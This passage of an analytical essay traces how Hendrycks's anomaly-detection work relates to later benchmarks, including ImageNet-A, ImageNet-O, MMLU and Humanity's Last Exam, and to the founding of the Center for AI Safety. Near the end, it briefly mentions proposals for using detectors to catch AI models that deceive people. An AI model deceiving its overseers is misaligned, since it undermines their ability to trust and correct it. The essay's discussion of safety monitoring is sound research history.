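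Training on artificial distortions can help with some natural changes, as Hendrycks and colleagues argued, and the measure used by Taori and colleagues confirms this. These are mostly changes in texture and blur, which the distortions resemble. But Taori and colleagues were right that a good score on corruptions is weak evidence about natural changes in general. Results on French shopfronts, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 all support that claim.

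### What web-scale models changed

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It can classify images zero-shot, using only the class names and no labelled examples from ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, compares it with ImageNet models on seven tests with natural images, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these tests by up to 75%.

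The researchers then used ImageNet's training photographs to fit a classifier to CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate to about three years of progress in the field. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. It rose on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet itself, and barely changed on two video tests. Based on the trend that Taori and colleagues measured, such a large gain on ImageNet should have raised accuracy on the other tests too, so the extra training removed most of CLIP's effective robustness.

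CLIP's advantage could have come from its captions or from its pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes a direct test. The researchers trained some models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions and others on the same photographs with class labels. Both kinds were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP, which suggests the advantage came from the pictures. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do improve robustness. Models trained on images alone have since come close to the best caption-trained models on ImageNet-R, so captions are at least not necessary for doing well on it.

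The web-scale results also explain why ten times more labelled data hardly helped in 2020. ImageNet-21K added more photographs, but models needed other kinds of pictures to get better at recognising renditions. Taori and colleagues had similarly found that training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The variety of training data seems to matter more than the quantity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of altered or unusual image, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Ten times more training data was associated with a drop of only about 3 percentage points in the rate at which the alterations caused errors. Meta's DINOv2 did best, although some of its rivals had trained on roughly 155 times more data.

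These results don't show that web-scale models have learned to handle unfamiliar images. CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. Its developers found almost no similar images in the training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation and mostly benefits from training data so varied that few things are unfamiliar. If they are right, models score high on ImageNet-R largely because they saw cartoons and plush toys in training, and the 2020 warning about Instagram applies to nearly every leading model.

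### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report results on these tests. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) presented a Meta model that learns from images without labels or captions. They froze each model they compared, trained a simple classifier on its features using ImageNet's photographs, and tested the classifier on the other test sets. The table shows some of their results, with lower scores being better for ImageNet-C.

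| Model | Learns mainly from | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core | Images and text | 92.2% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 92.2% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and text | 85.2% | 81.6% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 81.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

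These figures also bear on the old dispute. SigLIP 2 is far better than DINOv2 on renditions and clearly worse on corruptions. Among the nine models with scores on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, the two tests put 24 of 35 pairs in the same order, leaving out one tie, where chance would give about half. Performance on corruptions is still only a rough guide to performance on renditions.

Scores on ImageNet-R are also nearing the maximum. *IronViT* (2026), a September report on a new image model, lists a smaller PE-Core model at 95.3% on ImageNet-R and 90.2% on ImageNet-A, both zero-shot. In 2020 a standard ResNet-50 scored 36.1% and 2.2%. The graduate students who built ImageNet-A estimated their own accuracy at about 90%.

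Zero-shot tests may also include the type of image in the prompt. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) begins the text for each ImageNet-R class name with "This is an artistic rendering of". Because this prompt indicates in advance that the images are art, the test measures less fully how the model handles an unexpected kind of image, which was its purpose.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

*Natural Adversarial Examples* comes close to a controlled experiment on why some of these benchmarks lasted. The same researchers made a robustness test, ImageNet-A, and a detection test, ImageNet-O, and filtered both with the same kind of network. They published both in the same paper, although they added ImageNet-O six months later.

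For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They deleted every picture that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and every picture for which it gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They also limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear, and then chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students kept 80.

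ImageNet-O consists of pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers took them from the larger ImageNet-22K and kept the ones that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the 1,000 classes. The softmax baseline misses these anomalies, so ImageNet-O is a direct product of the anomaly detection work, whereas building ImageNet-A required only a classifier.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O were both very hard at first. ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of ImageNet-A correctly, and AugMix raised this only to 3.8%. On ImageNet-O, the softmax baseline with ResNet-50 had an area under the precision-recall curve of 16.2%, slightly worse than the 16.7% expected from guessing. Newer detectors made almost no difference. The researchers left out Outlier Exposure because its inventors had not got it to work on full-size ImageNet images. Two of those inventors were also working on other papers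 in this line of research.

Progress soon came faster on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-O. DeiT-base, a newer type of network, reached 28.2% on ImageNet-A but only 24.8% on ImageNet-O. Taori and colleagues found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Filtering with one network had produced pictures that were especially hard for networks of that generation. Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A with Swag, a language test built by a similar kind of filtering. The best model on Swag scored 59% at publication, and a new one reached 86% two months later, just above a human expert's score.

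ImageNet-A nevertheless stayed in use, while ImageNet-O mostly did not. Among five papers on image models from 2025 and 2026, DINOv3, IronViT and Finetune Like You Pretrain report both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The study by Zimmerli and colleagues reports ImageNet-R but not ImageNet-A, and *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) measures image classification on ordinary ImageNet alone. None of the five reports ImageNet-O. This sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it fits the contrast between ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O.

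Detection researchers, the natural users of ImageNet-O, have other collections to choose from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) reports results on photographs of textures and on OpenImage-O, which is unrelated to ImageNet-O despite its name. Li and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD in their criticism of detectors. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a detection paper from October, cites a 2023 attempt to repair the ImageNet detection tests. Unlike robustness researchers, who kept their benchmarks and added to them, detection researchers kept replacing theirs.

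ImageNet-A has probably attracted more people than ImageNet-O because it is easier to use. Anyone with a classifier can run it on ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures and count the right answers. For ImageNet-O, they must also choose an anomaly score and a set of normal pictures, and the result then depends on the detector as well as the model. The filtering cannot explain the difference, because both tests use it. Slow progress cannot explain it either, since a test with room for improvement ought to attract people.

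Changes in how researchers train models have also hurt ImageNet-O more than ImageNet-A. Its creators advised using only models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because the test "becomes trivial" for a model trained on ImageNet-22K. Few leading models now meet that condition. A model trained on the web has probably seen most of the objects in ImageNet-O, so it is no longer clear in what sense they are anomalies. Extra training data makes ImageNet-A easier too, but identifying the object in each picture is still a meaningful task.

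Luck also helped ImageNet-A survive. Rohan Taori did the most to question the value of ImageNet-C's gains, but he and his colleagues included its sister benchmark ImageNet-A in their comparison. CLIP's makers then used ImageNet-A as one of their seven natural tests. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) treated ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches as the five natural tests for ImageNet models, and researchers who want to compare a new model with CLIP have a reason to run the same five. ImageNet-O had no similar backing, and it would not have fitted a comparison based on accuracy.

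The comparison supports the claim that this group's tests outlasted its detectors, but it weakens the link to anomaly detection because, of the two tests by the same researchers, the one that measured anomaly detection faded. Other researchers imitated ImageNet-A's idea. For example, *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes a similar set of difficult pictures for models that locate objects.

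### Rival tests and where ImageNet-R came from

Several other groups published tests for ImageNet models in 2019, before ImageNet-R:

- **ImageNetV2** repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, though a later analysis, which Steinhardt co-wrote, put the drop at about 3.6 points after correcting for how the photographs were selected.
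- **Stylized-ImageNet** replaced the textures in ImageNet photographs with those of paintings. *Natural Adversarial Objects* describes its purpose as revealing how strongly networks depend on texture.
- **ObjectNet** has about 50,000 photographs of household objects. As *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains, its makers asked crowd workers to vary the background, rotation and viewpoint. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
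- **ImageNet-Sketch** has 50,000 black-and-white drawings covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

None of these tests needed an anomaly detector or a theory of anomalies. ImageNetV2 tested whether models developed over a decade of work on one test set did well only on that set, and Stylized-ImageNet came from a question about how networks recognize objects. Even without the anomaly detection work, researchers in 2020 would have had tests with new photographs, odd viewpoints, altered textures and drawings.

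ImageNet-R borrowed from these rivals. Its workers used a modified version of ImageNetV2's collection tool, and its images include drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Its main hypothesis about texture came from the group behind Stylized-ImageNet. It also took from ImageNet-A the idea of using 200 classes in which every error is a clear mistake. The paper cites neither the softmax baseline nor Outlier Exposure.

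Steven Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, offers some evidence for a closer connection, since it covers both ImageNet-R and the street-scene detection benchmark. Basart defined robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions" and counted detection as part of it, because a system that flags strange inputs can hand them to a person. But he wrote this in 2021, after both benchmarks existed, and grouping them in a thesis does not show that one led to the other.

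ImageNet-Sketch is the strongest evidence that ImageNet-R did not depend on the detection work. It appeared a year before ImageNet-R and already let researchers measure how badly a network trained on photographs handled drawings. When Taori and colleagues ran their models on both tests, the results followed the same broad pattern. ImageNet-R was still not redundant, because it added toys, sculptures and embroidery, and recent papers often report both tests.

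## MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

Of the three benchmarks in the claim, MMLU is the furthest in subject from the work of 2016 to 2019, as it contains no photographs, corruptions or anomalies. It is also the most widely used, with more than 100 million downloads by July 2024, so the claim about benchmarks depends heavily on whether MMLU belongs to the anomaly detection work.

### The questions and the scoring

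University students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Each of the 57 subjects has at least 100 test questions, plus five used as worked examples.

One of the easier questions, from high school mathematics, is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are:

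- (A) 75
- (B) 76
- (C) 22
- (D) 23

The answer is B, since the list includes both 25 and 100. A harder question, from law, describes an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a no-trespassing sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. Each option combines a yes or no on damages with a legal reason, so a model has to choose the right reason as well as the right outcome.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, in four steps:

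1. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject.
2. Up to five solved questions from that subject follow.
3. The test question comes next, with its four options and the word "Answer:".
4. The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and the highest is its answer.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 12%, B 41%, C 20% and D 9%, with the other 18% spread over the rest of its vocabulary. Its answer is B, the option with the highest probability. If B is right, the model gets one point, the same as if it had given B 99%. The researchers chose this format because written answers are hard to grade and have no standard metric, whereas multiple-choice answers can be scored by counting the correct letters.

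MMLU also came without a large training set. Earlier language benchmarks usually supplied thousands of practice questions, and models could learn the question writers' quirks from these. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to use what they had already learned from internet text, as a person learns law mostly from books rather than old exam papers.

### First results

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a network, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. These were the scores in 2020:

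| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 26.0% |
| Crowd workers without special training | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

Where an exam's results were available, the researchers based the expert figure on the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile. That score is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the other subjects, they made what they call an educated guess.

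UnifiedQA had far fewer parameters than GPT-3 but did better because its developers had trained it on other question-answering datasets. Even a version with 60 million parameters scored 29.3%, more than GPT-3 with 13 billion. Examples in the prompt also mattered, since the largest GPT-3 scored only about 37.7% without them.

GPT-3 was also very uneven across subjects. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could spell out PEMDAS, the school mnemonic for the order of operations, but calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

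Training RoBERTa, a smaller model, on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised its score on professional law only from 32.8% to 36.1%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, said it was unclear whether simply building larger models would solve the test.

### What MMLU took from the detection work

Besides sharing five authors with the CAOS paper, MMLU borrowed a piece of method from the detection work. To measure whether GPT-3 knew when it was wrong, the MMLU paper uses a quantity called the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, and one of the two papers it cites for this is Outlier Exposure. The calculation sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

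RMS calibration error = √( Σ wᵢ · (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)² )

Here wᵢ is the share of all answers in group *i*, and squaring gives large gaps extra weight. In another invented example, a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 15% of them right, then answers 40 more with 50% confidence and gets 10% right. The gaps are 75 and 40 percentage points, and the error is √(0.6 × 0.75² + 0.4 × 0.40²), or about 63%.

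Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3's calibration error on elementary mathematics was 19.4%. A simpler measure, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, reached 24 points in the worst subject, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects was 0.63. With five examples, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81.

GPT-3's confidence here is the probability of the letter it chose, so the experiment is close to error prediction with the softmax baseline. When asked for the number of chromosomes in human body cells, GPT-3 chose 23, which is the number of pairs, instead of 46. Its confidence was 97.5%, so a detector with any sensible threshold would have missed this error.

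But MMLU would be a complete benchmark without the calibration results. Its commonly quoted score measures only accuracy, and the paper opens with a different problem, which is that models were quickly outgrowing existing tests. The top models beat people within a year on GLUE, a 2018 collection of tasks meant to measure general language understanding, and about as quickly on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. They were also approaching human performance on HellaSwag, Physical IQA and CosmosQA, three tests of common sense from 2019. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that the common-sense tests covered abilities almost every child has, although models had by then been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books. This argument for harder tests does not depend on the idea of out-of-distribution inputs.

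Shared authorship doesn't show that MMLU grew out of the anomaly detection work either, because it links MMLU just as directly to a different project. Five of MMLU's seven authors also wrote *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced a test of whether models can predict common moral judgements. MMLU took some of its moral questions from that test, and the researchers singled out GPT-3's poor results on law and morality as worrying. So they had a safety motive, but it concerned human values. The MMLU paper cites Outlier Exposure and the ImageNet-A paper but not the softmax baseline.

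GPT-3 explains the timing of MMLU better than anomaly detection does. OpenAI published it in May 2020, about four months before the benchmark. Its 13-billion-parameter version still scored near chance, so a year earlier most language models would have scored near 25% on MMLU, and researchers would have learned very little from it. Testing computers with exams was not new either, since the Aristo project had reported a computer's grades on New York's school science exams in 2019. Even without the anomaly detection work, somebody would very probably have compiled a broad exam for language models soon after GPT-3. That exam might well have lacked a calibration check, which is about the only part of MMLU that one can safely credit to the detection work.

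### Saturation, wrong answers and leaked questions

Larger models more or less solved MMLU. By mid-2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B all scored about 88%, close to the estimated score for experts, and later models passed 90%. MMLU had remained difficult for models for nearly four years, compared with one year for GLUE.

At such scores, errors in the answer key start to matter. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, published in June 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of the questions by hand. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Virology was by far the worst subject they reported, with faults in 57% of the questions. The answer key was wrong for 33%, another 14% were unclear, and 4% had more than one right answer.

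If six or seven questions in a hundred are faulty, a model that scores 90% may have made only three or four real mistakes, and differences of a point or two between leading models mean little. A score well above 93.5% would even be slightly suspicious, because the model could have matched wrong answers in the key by memorising them rather than by luck.

The researchers had worried about memorisation, or contamination, from the beginning. They reasoned that if GPT-3 had been trained on the questions, their wording would be very predictable to it and it would also answer them well. So they compared predictability with accuracy across subjects. Accuracy tended to be lower where the wording was more predictable, with a correlation of −0.43 without examples and −0.56 with them, which suggested that GPT-3 had not memorised the questions. This is reasonable evidence about GPT-3, though a comparison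 of whole subjects can't rule out a few leaked questions in each. The result doesn't apply to later models. The questions and answers have been on a public website since 2020, and a developer who trains on the open web could include them by accident.

Other researchers have repaired or extended the test. MMLU-Redux contains the audited questions, and MMMLU contains translations into other languages. MMLU-Pro, from June 2024, has about 12,000 harder questions with up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10% instead of 25%. The top models still score about 91% on MMLU-Pro, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that tracks several benchmarks.

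It is unclear how many developers still include a score on the original MMLU in their 2026 model reports. They have little reason to when comparing leading models, because even much harder tests no longer distinguish between them. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 science questions written by people with doctorates. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, removed it from its main index in September because leading models had saturated it. The company also gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private. MMLU is now mostly a reference point for how much models have improved, although its variants are still used, and a public leaderboard for MMMLU was still listing scores in May 2026.

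### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Hendrycks has said the idea for a replacement for MMLU came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought tests like it were too easy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Its link to MMLU is much clearer than MMLU's link to anomaly detection. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the organisers, and two more of MMLU's authors, Andy Zou and Dawn Song, were among the contributors.

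A version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how the organisers recruited nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Questions had to have a short, checkable answer that a web search would not find. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds' tails supports.

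The selection went as follows:

1. The contributor tried the question on several leading models. It went forward only if they failed, or, for multiple choice, if on average they did worse than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject commented on each question and helped to improve it, which left about 6,000 candidates.
3. Organisers and trained experts approved the final set. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private, to detect models that had trained on the public ones.

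About 41% of the published questions are mathematics, and 14% include an image. About 24% are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact answer, which another AI model compares with the official one. Volunteers then checked the questions for errors until March 2025. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only when it could search the web, checked those by hand and removed the ones that were easy to find.

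The first step closely resembles the filtering behind ImageNet-A, but the resemblance does not establish that it also came from the earlier work. Swag had filtered language questions against models before ImageNet-A existed, and making ImageNet-A did not require a detector.

Filtering also makes the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, but the organisers had removed the questions that leading models of the time could answer. They acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They also warn against reading much into small changes near zero, since a model can guess the answer to a question it got wrong on an earlier attempt.

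### Calibration beside accuracy

HLE reports calibration more prominently than MMLU did. Its main results table has a calibration column beside the one for accuracy, and the organisers took their implementation of RMS calibration error from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper led by Hendrycks on image training and safety measures. The same measure appears in Outlier Exposure (2018), MMLU (2020), PixMix (2022) and HLE (2025), and it is the most direct technical connection between the detectors and the language benchmarks.

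For MMLU, confidence was the probability the model assigned to its answer, whereas for HLE the model is prompted to write its confidence, from 0% to 100%, with its answer.

The first two columns of figures below are from the *Nature* version. The last adds them together, which gives the highest average confidence a model could have had. (An RMS error is never smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.)

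| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

GPT-4o answered 97% of the questions incorrectly and nearly always gave high confidence. GPT-5 was clearly less overconfident, and its higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement. If it had answered every question with 92% confidence, its calibration error would have been 67% instead of 50%.

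The improvement did not continue steadily. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's scores from 1 May 2026, when the leading model had an accuracy of 46.44% and a calibration error of 51%. Its accuracy was 21 points higher than GPT-5's, but its calibration was no better. If the model had stated 75% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been only about 29%.

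Calibration error is still a poor substitute for a test of error detection. A model that gets 10% of the questions right and always states 10% confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right, so its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones would be 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found the reverse in 2016, when badly calibrated probabilities still separated noise from digits. The table of HLE results in *Nature* has no AUROC column, although AUROC was the standard metric for detectors.

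*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes a related criticism. HLE's main score gives no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%, because the expected gain is p − (1 − p). The calibration column doesn't remove this incentive as long as developers compete on accuracy. The paper also points out that calibration error measures only how well a model estimates its accuracy after it has answered, so a model that constantly makes things up can still be well calibrated.

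### Disputes over the answers

Testing questions on models first can raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 800 of the 950 sound ones, the filter keeps 150 sound questions and all 50 bad ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 25% before human review. These figures are invented, but the share of submissions that passes the filter, one in five, is about the same as HLE's.

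The benchmark therefore depended heavily on its reviewers, whom the organisers did not expect to check a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), put expert disagreement with the public set's answers at 15.4%, and at about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, reached a higher figure in July 2025 by combining human review with AI searches of the published literature. It estimated that about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's organisers partly replicated the finding and later launched HLE-Rolling, a version that they update as people report problems. An answer that conflicts with published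 papers is not always mistaken, since the papers can be wrong or disagree with one another, but a question with a disputed answer is still a bad exam question.

The largest audit comes from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

- 668 (27%) were usable exactly as released.
- 1,143 (46%) had a fault that experts could repair.
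- 689 (28%) remained uncertain.

The auditors recorded faults in the worked solutions, such as a missing step, as well as wrong answers, and they put questions in the uncertain group when they lacked the expertise to judge them. These figures therefore don't mean that only 27% of HLE's answers were right. They repaired only questions in mathematics and the sciences, where they could check the result.

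The auditors then tested eight models. Accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions accounted for the whole gain, they would make up roughly a quarter of the test, which is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology. The auditors also report a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or the official answer. Wrong answer keys can also distort HLE's calibration column, because a model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if that answer is marked wrong.

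The auditors used models to help find errors and suggest repairs, which is one reason for caution. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the suggestions influenced them, the corrected answers would lean towards the answers models tend to produce, which would also raise the scores.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a smaller study from September 2026, avoids some of these difficulties. It closely reviewed 99 of HLE's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one good answer. One, on metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The official solution assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it loses the point however good its reasoning is.

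Between a sixth and a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are probably unsound, several times the rate in MMLU. A likely cause is that Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models got wrong, whereas the students who compiled MMLU copied questions from existing exam materials without this filter.

### Scores in 2026

On 22 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. By November these were some of the scores on it:

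| Model | Developer | Accuracy on HLE-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 80.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 72.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 71.3% |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 44.9% |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 43.7% |

The best score on the full set had been 46.44% in May. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, correcting the questions raised scores by only 7 to 10 points, so better models probably account for much of the difference, though the smaller set may also be easier. HLE-Diamond still separates models well, with 26 points between the top Chinese model in the table and third-placed Gemini. But MMLU scores took almost four years to rise from 43.9% to 88%, while HLE scores have risen from under 10% to 80% in less than two, though the 80% is on the refined questions.

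*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, instead collects 544 problems that people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in front that have no steam. The best five models solved between 96% and 98% of the problems in a single attempt. The problems come in families of four similar ones, and the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to solve all four.

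Kelly and colleagues treat this as a serious lack of reliability that tests like HLE don't reveal. However, most of the fall follows from arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. Their findings about where the failures occur are more convincing. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text. A model can therefore do very well on HLE, where 86% of the questions have no image, and still make visual errors such as miscounting mugs.

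### The Remote Labor Index

Exam questions are also a poor test of whether a model can finish a job. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the human professional's. The best initial score was 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

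The index has a personal link to the detection work through Mazeika, who had worked on Outlier Exposure, CAOS and MMLU. The task has changed from flagging a strange photograph to delivering work that a client would accept.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two results are compatible because a freelancer's client pays for one finished project at a time, so success on 41% of projects is already worth money, but an employer would not keep someone who failed at more than half of their tasks.

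## Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks was the lead author on all three benchmarks in the claim, and the part of the claim about careers depends on him more than on anyone else. He released the softmax baseline as an undergraduate. Six years later, he and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. Hendrycks connects the anomaly detection work to the center, but that work may have had very little influence on its founding if he had decided to work on AI disasters before he wrote anything about anomalies.

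### Chicago and Berkeley

Hendrycks studied at the University of Chicago until 2018, then completed a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems*, a research agenda that Hendrycks had cited before they worked together. Part of his funding came from an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that treats the danger from advanced AI as one of its main priorities.

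Detection was not his first subject. In June 2016, four months before the baseline, he and Gimpel published GELU, an activation function, which is the small formula that a network applies to the numbers passing through it:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a random number from the standard bell curve is below x. An input of 2 becomes 1.95 and an input of −2 becomes −0.05, so large positive numbers barely change and large negative ones end up close to zero. The influential early language models BERT and GPT-2 used it. *Community Perspective*, a profile from Schmidt Sciences, which gave him a fellowship in 2023, credits him with methods used in state-of-the-art models. GELU would have made him known in machine learning even without his work on detectors, though it has no particular connection to safety.

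### Anomaly detection in the 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* links Hendrycks's earlier work on anomaly detection to the Center for AI Safety. It appeared in September 2021, when he was still a student, and sets out twelve research problems in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving AI systems goals that match human values) and systemic safety (the computer security and human decisions around a system). Anomaly detection is the first problem listed under monitoring.

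Hendrycks and colleagues wanted anomaly detectors to give early warning of hazards as well as pick out unusual images. They expected that organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers might one day operate powerful AI systems and need such warnings. They also wanted detectors to catch new kinds of misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack has good reason to choose a method that nobody has seen before, which a filter built from past cases would probably miss. When a detector raised an alarm, the system could switch to a cautious fallback and pass the case to a person. They also suggested that detectors could help people detect when a model was deceiving them.

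An appendix rates each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection is the only one of the twelve with top marks for both importance and tractability. It got two for neglectedness, since conferences already gave it some attention. Another table lists five types of hazard:

- known unknowns;
- unknown unknowns;
- emergence, meaning hazards that appear only as a system grows or its parts combine;
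- rare extreme events;
- adversaries and deception.

Anomaly detection is the only problem marked as helping with all five.

The high mark for tractability looks odd because, according to the main text, detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous. But a three meant that there were obvious easy gains to be made, which could be true even if existing methods worked badly. Those gains had not arrived five years later, when every conventional classifier tested on Fi-ImageNet-1k failed to flag most of the anomalous images.

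The paper barely mentions extinction, so readers in 2021 would have taken it to be about accidents and misuse. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had deliberately avoided terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and kept existential risk implicit, so as not to alienate academics. He added that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection is "an indispensable tool" for reducing existential risks from engineered microorganisms, deceptive AI systems and "black balls", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for inventions that by default destroy the civilisation that makes them. In a 2022 post with Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks discussed many of the same problems explicitly in terms of existential risk.

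The same comment helps to explain why someone with these worries spent years working with photographs. Many safety researchers at the time worked with simulated agents, as in DeepMind's gridworlds. Hendrycks thought that a catastrophe would probably involve an agent that plans, but that researchers could often study the underlying problems better in other settings.

### What the centre does

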